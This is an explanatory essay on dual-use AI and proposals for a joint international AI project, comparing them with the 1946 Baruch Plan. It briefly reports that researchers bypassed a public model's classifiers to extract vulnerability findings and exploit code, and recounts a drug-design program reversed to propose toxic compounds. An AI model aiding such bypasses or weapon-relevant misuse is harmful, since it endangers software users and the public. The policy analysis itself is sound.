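# Dual-Use AI and the Case for an International, Peaceful and Democratic Development Project

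## Dual use and the argument for building AI jointly

A technology is dual-use when the same equipment or knowledge can serve two opposed kinds of purpose. The term has two senses. In export-control law, it means goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. Governments may require a licence to export these even when the buyer is an ordinary company. Scientists and ethicists use the term more broadly, for work meant to do good that someone could use to cause harm. Tech Brew (2022), a technology newsletter, explained it that way in a report on drug-discovery software. The two senses don't always match. A criminal gang can use software to lock a hospital's records without any army being involved, and an army can use a mapping tool to deliver food, which is mostly harmless. The difference matters for any promise of "peaceful use", because a ban on military work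 would not cover fraud, sabotage or terrorism.

Artificial intelligence is dual-use in both senses, and some researchers and policy writers conclude from this that neither rival companies nor rival states should build the most powerful systems. They propose a joint project instead, an organisation in which several governments fund, oversee and carry out (or contract out) the development of powerful AI. In its most demanding form, the project is international, answers to democratic institutions and works only for peaceful purposes. The proposal covers frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) and the systems that developers hope will follow them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, though definitions vary in strictness. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

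### Capability, weights and chips

A model's capabilities, the file that contains it, and the hardware that runs it are all dual-use. Governments have much more control over some of these than others.

A general-purpose model has no military component that engineers could remove. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the security researcher Andrew Reddie (2026) points out that one model can support scientific research, software development, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and military planning for thousands or millions of users at once. Someone who asks a model to find a flaw in a program may want to fix it or exploit it, and much of the analysis is the same either way.

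An AI model's capabilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model and alter it. Weights are easy to copy, so nobody can reverse a theft or a publication. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to produce one. Weights are closer to a finished product. A person with moderate skill in machine learning who obtains them can skip training, which takes much more computing power than running the model.

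Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. It is also dual-use, since a data centre full of AI chips can train a medical model one month and a hacking tool the next. But chips are physical objects. As Sastry and colleagues argue, outsiders can detect large clusters of them, sellers can refuse to supply them, regulators can count them, and a handful of firms dominate the key steps in making them. Many ideas for policing an AI agreement therefore begin with compute monitoring. An inspector can infer a good deal about what a stock of uranium is for from its degree of enrichment, but a highly capable model could be for almost anything, which limits the popular comparison between AI and uranium.

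American export controls on AI first restricted sales of advanced chips to competing countries. A January 2025 rule extended the controls to model weights, but the Trump administration then adopted a policy of not enforcing it, according to a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In June 2026, the government tried to control access to a capability while the weights stayed on the developer's servers.

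### A drug-discovery model in reverse

One of the best-known demonstrations of dual-use AI came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that looks for drugs against rare and communicable diseases. The organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference asked it to explain how AI for drug discovery could be misused. The company's software, MegaSyn, generated candidate molecules and scored them, normally penalising toxicity. For the talk, the company reversed only the toxicity scoring, so that the software rewarded toxicity instead, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes. The program proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and many new structures that the software predicted to be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent, according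 to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The company made none of the molecules and did not continue the work.

The number counts predictions by a scoring program, and nobody tested any of them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory can fail in practice. She thought that regulation based on this result could be premature. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that the speed of the search could still help a weapons effort. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a design tool but left the toxicity of the products unknown. This narrower reading fits the evidence better.

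Even on that reading, the result supports a strong form of the dual-use claim. A drug designer needs a good model of toxicity to avoid it, so removing the dangerous knowledge would damage the useful tool. The experiment also shows a limit of joint development. MegaSyn was a specialised program running on an old consumer computer, and an international laboratory for frontier models would not stop someone from building a similar one. Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on compute have the same limit, since small specialised models with dangerous abilities can escape them. The MegaSyn researchers proposed milder remedies, such as screening users and offering the software only through an API, which lets people send requests to a program without holding a copy of it.

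### Mythos and the export order of June 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, chose restricted access of this kind in April 2026 for a far more general system. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The company said that the abilities that make such a model dangerous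 in the wrong hands also make it invaluable for defence. When it expanded the programme, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months.

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on what its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to trusted partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look harmful. Anthropic set them to block many innocent requests too, as a margin for error. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months before the release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

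Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own staff, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The models were commercial products and had not changed, but the government now treated them as a military concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy them, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official said the government also needed time to harden its own national-security systems, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

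It is less clear how dangerous Fable 5 was. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. The company had a commercial interest in that finding, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed its position in an open letter. The episode is only weak evidence that the public version endangered anyone.

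The US government's order is much better evidence about power. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived without details of the security concern and took effect immediately on a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards, but British users lost access along with everyone else.

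The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court over the order. The government exempted selected organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its security commitments. Restricted access has meanwhile become routine. In October 2026 Anthropic opened three tiers of access for vetted security professionals.

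### The argument in premises

Advocates of a joint project put the case in different ways, but its core runs as follows.

1. The benefits and the dangers of powerful AI come from the same capabilities.
2. So neither free release nor a permanent ban is acceptable. Free release spreads the dangers, and a ban gives up the benefits.
3. Development by rival companies or rival states brings racing, and it concentrates power in whoever gets ahead.
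4. States could instead build powerful AI together, verify that all parties keep the agreement, and hold the work to peaceful ends.
5. Hence states should set up a joint project.

MegaSyn and Mythos both bear out the empirical claim that a model's benefits and dangers share a source, but the claim holds less firmly for the product that reaches users. Fable 5 gave the public much of what Mythos 5 could do while withholding most of the help with attacks, though it also refused some honest users. So far as safeguards of this kind work, a developer can offer the benefits and hold back the dangers without any new international institution. But Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model fully resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and filters on a hosted service give no protection once someone has stolen the weights.

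The rejection of both free release and a ban rests partly on fact and partly on a value judgement that the benefits are worth some risk. It also overlooks many options between the two extremes, including staged release, vetted access, licensing and safeguards. Everything that happened to Mythos in 2026 fell within this range. A joint project is one more such option, so ruling out the extremes does not establish the case for it. Time pressure favours a more ambitious scheme, because if rivals catch up within a year, one company's restraint provides only a year's delay.

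Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, argued in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 for an international ban on superintelligence alone. Drug-discovery software and bug-finding tools could remain legal under such a ban, so the objection that a ban throws away AI's benefits has much less force against it. Miotti's reason for a ban also counts against a joint laboratory, because if no known technique would keep humans in control of a superintelligent system, it hardly matters which countries run the laboratory that builds it.

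The evidence on racing is suggestive. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) expected the geopolitical rewards of AI to make states reluctant to regulate it, and noted that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness. Sastry and colleagues add that a company or region that slows down alone has no assurance that others will follow. Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern, since its announcement that it was holding Mythos back also said that the United States and its allies must maintain a decisive lead in AI.

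The worry about concentrated power is harder to use as an argument for joint development, because a joint project concentrates power too. Sastry and colleagues write that a private company making decisions that affect all of humanity has a legitimacy problem, and that an international body with a representative set of democratically accountable members would have less of one. They also write that centralising control in one organisation could, in the worst case, make it easier for an oppressive government to monopolise the technology. The worry therefore supports a joint project only if the project's constitution is better than the arrangements it replaces, and Sastry and colleagues found no widespread agreement on what that constitution should be.

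The fourth premise combines several predictions and has the weakest evidence. Rivals have certainly built expensive things together. The United States, China and Russia are all members of the fusion experiment ITER, and American and Russian agencies cooperate on the International Space Station. But neither project produces anything as immediately useful to a military as a program that can break into operating systems. A joint project could also succeed at building AI but fail to keep its use peaceful, or fail at verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. It would also carry a risk of breakout, in which a member leaves or breaks the agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. A member that copied the model's weights before leaving would have a working model immediately.

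Sastry and colleagues suggest that members could raise their contributions step by step, each matching the others, and that the more a state had contributed to the common project, the less likely it would be to have a secret one of similar size. But reliable verification would help the competing proposals just as much. Miotti relies on the same narrow chip supply chain and visible data centres to enforce a prohibition. States that could verify that there were no outside projects could also enforce limits on AI without sharing a laboratory.

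Even if every premise is true, they don't show that building AI jointly is better than limits with inspection or national programmes with good safeguards. If one leading state stays out, the joint project may also become another competitor in the race it was meant to end. Ho and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that a technically strong neutral coalition might calm a race by giving each state less to lose from falling behind.

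### From scientific panel to sole developer

International cooperation on AI can range from a committee that writes reports to a body with a monopoly on development. Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, sorted the possible tasks into four institutional models.

| Institution | Main work | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Builds expert consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little existing research; political pressure |
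| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Sets safety standards, helps states apply them, perhaps monitors compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization; International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Slow procedures; persuading states to take part |
| AI Safety Project | Runs large-scale technical research on making AI reliable and hard to misuse | The physics laboratory CERN; ITER | Access to companies' models; drawing safety staff away from developers |
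| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquires or develops frontier AI and spreads access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading dual-use technology; poor infrastructure in the countries meant to benefit |

The Collaborative is the only body in the proposal that might build frontier models. It could instead buy access from companies or pay them to develop what its members need. One of its purposes is benefit sharing, which means giving countries that do not build powerful AI a share of the income, access or other gains from it. Another is to persuade states to accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI by offering them access to its technology in return.

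Dual use motivates the case for building AI jointly, but it is also an obstacle to doing so. The Collaborative has to give many countries access to advanced AI, and Ho and colleagues doubt that it can do this without spreading dangerous capabilities if the strongest systems are general-purpose and easy to copy. The models best suited to defending everyone's infrastructure would be among the easiest to misuse. Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI in non-peaceful ways, which could leave out some of the governments whose rivalry the project was meant to reduce. They say it is unclear whether the Collaborative is viable as an institution for legitimately controlled technology, and they do not claim that their four groupings are the best available.

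A sole developer would go beyond all four, since its members would also have to stop anyone else from building frontier models. Sastry and colleagues see some appeal in moving a large share of frontier development into one international institution. If each additional developer brings its own safety and security risks, guarding one site may be more efficient than guarding many, and the project could halt whenever a member raised a serious concern. They also give the counterargument that separate developers try different approaches to safety and may learn faster. The closest historical design is the Atomic Development Authority of the 1946 Baruch Plan, an American proposal to place atomic energy under an international authority, an approach then called international control.

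## The Baruch Plan and what it shows about AI

Proposals for international control of atomic energy are older than the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project, the secret American bomb programme, and to open talks before an arms race began. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the episode written with AI in mind, notes that Bohr's memorandum to Roosevelt called for a full exchange of information and a guarantee of common security, but did not explain how control would work. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but the main impression he left was that he might be a security risk.

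Two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, made a similar case from inside the government in September 1944. They expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history of the bomb programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, usually estimated twenty years. Groves's estimate prevailed, partly because his secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and others from arguing with him openly.

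After Hiroshima the idea moved quickly into official policy. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up the next month. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, did most of the drafting. The other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

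### How the Atomic Development Authority would have worked

The consultants finished in under eight weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, began from the dual-use problem. Developing atomic power and developing atomic bombs share most of the same steps. If a treaty banned only bombs, each country would still have its own mines and reactors, and other countries would have to rely on its good faith or on inspectors.

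The consultants first tried to design an inspection system for such a treaty, and unanimously gave up. A single uranium separation plant of one common type would have needed about 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have had to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, and perhaps students. The consultants also thought that a body that only policed would struggle to recruit good staff and would fall behind the science, leaving it unable to search intelligently for factories that used principles it didn't know about.

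Their solution was to change what counted as a violation. An international Atomic Development Authority would have a monopoly on every activity that solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, turning it into fissionable material (the uranium-235 or plutonium that explodes), and building the weapon. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, separation plants and plutonium reactors, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law, so the mine itself would be the "red light" and inspectors would not have to prove what the ore was for.

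Nations and companies would do the safer work under licence, including making radioactive tracers for medicine, running small research reactors and, later, operating some power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which contained an added isotope meant to make it useless for explosives unless someone removed the isotope in a large and difficult operation. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a government diverting the fuel from one licensed power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons. The licensed reactors would depend on material from the Authority's own reactors, so about half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly. If the Authority suspected a secret site, it could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned for access.

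The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse. A United Nations guard could do little against the host country's army, so they wanted to protect against seizure by spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". If one government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know, and the other countries would have similar plants on theirs. But a breakdown would then leave several countries with the means to make bombs, which only the United States had in 1946. The consultants accepted this risk because they expected the American monopoly to end anyway.

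The Authority would have been a full joint project, with development and enforcement in one organisation. The consultants thought that each function needed the other. They believed that only a body at the front of research would recognise a new route to the bomb, and that only constructive work would attract the scientists it needed. Advocates of an international AI laboratory can use the same argument, because an inspector who has never trained a frontier model will probably struggle to recognise a new way of hiding one. This is a better argument than a general appeal to cooperation.

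### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the Commission on 14 June, kept most of the consultants' design, including the monopoly on dangerous work, the licences and the dispersed plants. Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such a penalty in the Security Council, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke the atomic agreement. He argued that time would be short, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

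The consultants had left it to later negotiation to decide when the United States would stop making atomic bombs. Baruch also set a condition: production would stop, and existing bombs would be disposed of, only after a control system with punishments was in effective operation. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he also returned mining and refining to private industry. Baruch was less definite in his speech, which put raw materials under the Authority's "dominion" and allowed the form of control to vary with the deposit.

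Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order five days later. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) was three pages long. The Australian delegation to the United Nations reported to its government that signatories would promise not to use atomic weapons, forbid making or keeping them, and destroy all stocks within three months. Each country's own law would set the penalties. The New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946) that Gromyko wanted to keep the veto "in any circumstances".

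| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them but promise not to make weapons |
| American bombs | Date left to negotiation | Given up once control works | Destroyed within three months |
| Response to violations | Early warning, with plants in many countries | Fixed penalties and no veto | National penalties, with the veto kept |

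Gromyko argued in July that making atomic weapons was incompatible with the principle of using atomic energy only for peace, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Days later he denied that his plan relied on national action alone, saying that the Security Council could impose sanctions. But if the veto stayed, the Soviet Union could block any sanction against itself. Gromyko also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to another report, *Atomic Energy Control*. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and designed to obscure the basic issue of inspection. In his telegram, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), he suggested that Washington offer to discuss the control of all weapons to win back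 the moral advantage.

Each side asked the other to take the larger risk first. Gromyko's draft would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory under Baruch's plan while American factories kept making bombs.

On 30 December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Nobody cast a veto that month, although popular accounts often say that the Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council, and even Zaidi and Dafoe place the December vote there. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported the Commission's vote for the New York Herald Tribune, which expected Gromyko to oppose the report once it reached the Council. The Commission's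 chairman sent it there the next day, according to the record of a later UN Security Council meeting. The two abstentions still ended any realistic hope for the plan, because a control system without the Soviet Union could not stop a Soviet bomb.

The talks dragged on. The Soviet Union made further proposals in June 1947, according to an American government chronology in the ICAAD archive, and the United States later proposed suspending the Commission's work. In August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union surprised most American military planners by testing its first atomic bomb. The two countries' combined stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

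### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several obstacles were each serious enough to defeat the plan, so removing one would not have saved it. They doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have been enough.

One obstacle was the order of the plan's steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium it had. The plan asked Moscow to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then left, having given up little. On paper, the survey of raw materials applied to every country. The problem also predated Baruch, since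 the consultants had put control of raw materials first too. They assured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during the transition, which the Soviet government had good reason to read as a warning.

Inspection was another obstacle. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown its air force where to find the Soviet atomic plants. The Soviets had reason to fear an attack, since several American generals argued for a preventive one during the American atomic monopoly, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. Stalin also opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and openness could have weakened his regime at home. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without appearing to threaten the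 Soviet Union's existence.

Neither government wanted to give up the bomb. Historians believe that Stalin was fully committed to building one from August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The introduction to the University of Maryland's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, concludes a little more cautiously that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. In Washington, many officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and few worried about an arms race, which they expected to win.

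Some of the plan's public supporters were insincere. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946, around the time of Baruch's speech, the American administration was negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviet government was doing much the same, and also hoped to learn about the American programme. Historians now think Baruch had little or no commitment to international control. His team preferred no agreement to a compromise, because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. Byrnes had set up the Acheson committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy in the State Department and away from Congress. The consultants do seem to have believed in their plan, but by mid-1947 even Oppenheimer had asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

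Baruch made matters worse by concentrating on the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann objected that the issue hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, up to declaring war, whatever the Security Council's procedures. But Baruch had told the American public so often that the issue was essential that he had little room to compromise on it.

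The case for overdetermination is strong for 1946, although it is weaker on the Soviet side. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy. Gromyko's recollection also allows another reading. If Stalin refused partly because he was sure that Truman would keep his bombs, a believable American offer might have changed his mind. But it is hard to say what would have made an offer believable after the quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran and the exposure of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946. The conclusion is less certain for 1944. Bohr wanted to approach Moscow while the two countries were still allies and neither had a bomb, but nobody tried it.

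### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Zaidi and Dafoe do not treat the nuclear case as a close model for AI. They list many differences, most of which make a joint AI project look harder than the Authority. Their list dates from 2021, and some of it is out of date.

Governments owned and paid for nearly everything in early nuclear technology, while private companies develop most AI. Baruch could offer American atomic plants to the Authority because they belonged to his government. A president who offered a frontier model to an international body would be offering the property of a company and its investors. The export order of June 2026 showed that the American government can make a company shut off a model almost at once. A joint project would need a government to transfer the weights, the chips and several hundred willing researchers to an international laboratory, and the order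 did not show that a government could do this.

Zaidi and Dafoe also describe AI as more open and international than nuclear technology, whose basic science was public but whose production methods were secret. This difference has narrowed for frontier AI. After restricted releases such as that of Mythos Preview, a state joining a project in 2026 would have valuable secrets to share and reasons to withhold them. Exclusive control is still harder than it would be if AI were less open, because people outside an agreement can read much of the research.

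The economic difference is larger. Barnard and colleagues could propose a world monopoly on uranium because it had few commercial uses at the time. Much of the economy already uses AI, and the chips that train a frontier model also do ordinary commercial work, so a new data centre is not suspicious in the way a new uranium mine would have been in 1946. An AI agreement could still make one activity unlawful in itself, such as training a model above a set amount of compute without permission. Inspectors would then have to find out what was happening inside lawful buildings, a task that Barnard and colleagues had tried to avoid.

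Zaidi and Dafoe expect verification to be harder for AI in general, since outsiders can detect nuclear tests and the nuclear supply chain is easier to control without disrupting industry. The difference is smaller for the most advanced chips, which depend on a narrow supply chain much as atomic energy depended on uranium, and greater for finished models. The strategic balance of plants assumed that everyone would notice a seizure and that the thief would then need perhaps a year to make a bomb. If someone copied a model's weights, the theft might go unnoticed and the thief might be able to use the model much sooner. Spreading an AI project's data centres among its members would still stop one government from switching off everyone else, but it would give much less warning of a theft.

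The strategic value of nuclear weapons also plateaus. Once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, more warheads add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau for AI. If they are right, a leading country gives up more by joining a project than the United States would have given up in 1946, and a member that cheats gains more from a small secret lead. Countries that are behind would have a stronger reason to join, but recruiting the leader was already the harder task in 1946.

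The consultants wrote after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities at the end of a world war. The shock helped turn an idea from a physicist's memorandum into American policy within two years. AI has caused no comparable catastrophe, and its accident risks are harder to picture and depend more on theory. Advocates of an international AI project may not get such a political opening, or may get it too late to use it. Even a disaster may not lead to an agreement, since Hiroshima also made Stalin speed up his bomb programme.

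AI also differs from nuclear technology in safety. Zaidi and Dafoe think accidents with AI will be harder to prevent because AI systems, unlike bombs and reactors, are intelligent and adapt. The Authority's designers mainly worried about who would hold the plants. An AI project would also have to keep control of the systems it built, and international ownership does not solve that problem.

A few differences make international control more promising for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than in 1946 and that their interests clashed less completely. Their view of those interests looks optimistic now that the Commerce Department has cited Chinese and Russian military intelligence to justify its June 2026 order. They also suggest, more promisingly for AI, that the two superpowers could have found a symmetrical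 bargain on international control more easily if their military power had been equal. In AI the gap between leader and follower may be months, judging by Anthropic's forecast of how soon other companies would match Mythos, and no country has a monopoly like the one the United States had in 1946.

### Lessons that survive the differences

The problem of who moves first applies to AI almost unchanged. The terms of any joint project have to specify when the leading country stops its own work, when the others open their facilities, and who is exposed in between. Groups that invoke the Baruch Plan for AI today need an answer to Wallace's objection, because other countries will see a plan that lets the leader leave with little to lose as a trap. Shorter steps, with both sides giving something up at each one, would reduce the problem but not remove it, since the two sides may disagree about what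 each concession is worth.

The history of denaturing shows the risk of relying on a technical fix. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process, but they based much of their distinction between safe and dangerous work on it. Doubts spread at once. Twelve days after the report's publication, a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that Groves had called together leading project scientists to consider how much safety denaturing gave. Baruch said in June that the public had overestimated it, and later experience did not support the idea. The safeguards on Fable 5 serve a similar function, and an agreement that depends on such safeguards should also specify what happens if someone defeats them.

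Leaders can badly misjudge how long a lead will last. Groves overestimated the American atomic lead by about sixteen years, which made international control seem less urgent to Truman. Secrecy made his mistake harder to catch. It also confused military planners, who assumed in January 1946 that they would need 196 atomic bombs. The country had about seven at the end of that year, and Truman was visibly shocked to learn in 1947 how few there were. AI companies and security agencies now hold much of the evidence about the strongest models, so governments deciding whether to join an international project would need independent experts with access to that evidence.

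Delay also made nuclear weapons harder to verify. In an article written nearly four decades later, the IAEA said the Commission's deadlock ended the last chance for a world free of nuclear weapons. While the American stockpile was small, the government could not have hidden a significant number of bombs from an international inspection, but as stockpiles grew, any count became less certain. Chips and copies of model weights are also easier to count before they spread, which supports making an inventory early, even if governments are not ready to build anything together.

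Political support can be broad but shallow. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought that other countries would soon have it anyway. The alliance behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report included idealists, officials protecting their departments and hard-headed nationalists. Zaidi and Dafoe think that the nationalists' support was probably necessary, but they were also the first to withdraw it when relations with Moscow worsened. A government's willingness to endorse a joint AI project is therefore weak evidence of its intentions. Contributing money, giving access to facilities or halting some national work would be much better evidence.

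These lessons come from a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe stress. They advise readers to study how people formed beliefs and made choices during the episode, and not to treat its outcome as the main evidence. We cannot infer from one failure in 1946 how often such proposals fail, especially if Stalin's personal views were decisive. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary, and the plan does show that a government with a monopoly on a decisive weapon can formally offer to give it up. But under the terms Truman's government proposed, it would disarm last, and many of its officials did not expect the Soviet Union to accept.

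The episode also provides evidence only about negotiation, because the Atomic Development Authority was never created. Nobody knows whether it would have attracted good scientists, stayed out of its members' quarrels or detected a secret programme in time. The later record of nuclear safeguards provides some evidence about inspection, but under those safeguards governments kept their own reactors and enrichment plants, an arrangement the consultants had considered hopeless.

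## The case for a project led by democracies

The consultants of 1946 designed their Authority for every country, including the Soviet Union. Several recent proposals for AI instead start with a group of democracies and let other countries join later or share the benefits without joining. Their supporters expect a small group to agree faster than the whole world could, and they trust it more than a single government or company. Some want a network of laboratories, so that if one fails the others can make up for it, while others want a single project with a monopoly on frontier development.

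### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues for several laboratories in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He expects regulation to fail somewhere, because some countries will have weak rules, companies and armies may skimp on safety, and criminals will ignore the law. Someone could then build or release a rogue AI, a powerful system that pursues harmful goals whether or not a person intended it to. Bengio's backup plan is to have safe AI systems that are at least as capable ready to defend against it.

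Laboratories in several democracies would build these systems. Each would be a non-profit, independent of its government but mostly publicly funded. Its only mission would be defence against rogue AI, and its rules would forbid using AI to gain military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards for the network and might pool computing power and some of the funding. It would also work with a global body that included non-democratic countries, since those countries would need some of the same safety methods. The laboratories would share their progress with one another but keep much of it secret from everyone else, because an attacker who knew the defences could design around them.

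Bengio rejects for-profit laboratories because investors would push for market share and companies would hide important discoveries from one another. He points out that a non-autonomous AI is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. Governments might misuse the work too, so he wants the democracies to jointly negotiate the funding and rule out any attempt at dominance.

If one member's democracy collapsed, or one laboratory lost control of a system, the other laboratories would have AI of similar strength for defence. This protection is limited because laboratories that share their methods may also share their mistakes, so all the defensive systems could have the same flaw. Similar strength also helps only where defence can keep up with attack. A model like Mythos can help repair the software flaws that a similar model would exploit, but no model can recall a released pathogen.

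LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025, is the closest thing to one of these laboratories. It is developing "Scientist AI", a system to monitor and restrain AI agents. In September 2026 it secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada. Canada's AI minister welcomed the investment as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", a mild example of the national interest that Bengio wanted to keep out of the laboratories' mission.

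Bengio supports regulation as well as laboratories. In October 2026, he and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

### A public good, and a partnership without the superpowers

In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names three kinds of catastrophic risk: weak actors causing destructive chaos, strong actors concentrating power, and humans losing control to rogue AIs. He argues that because these risks are global, societies should manage transformative AI as a global public good.

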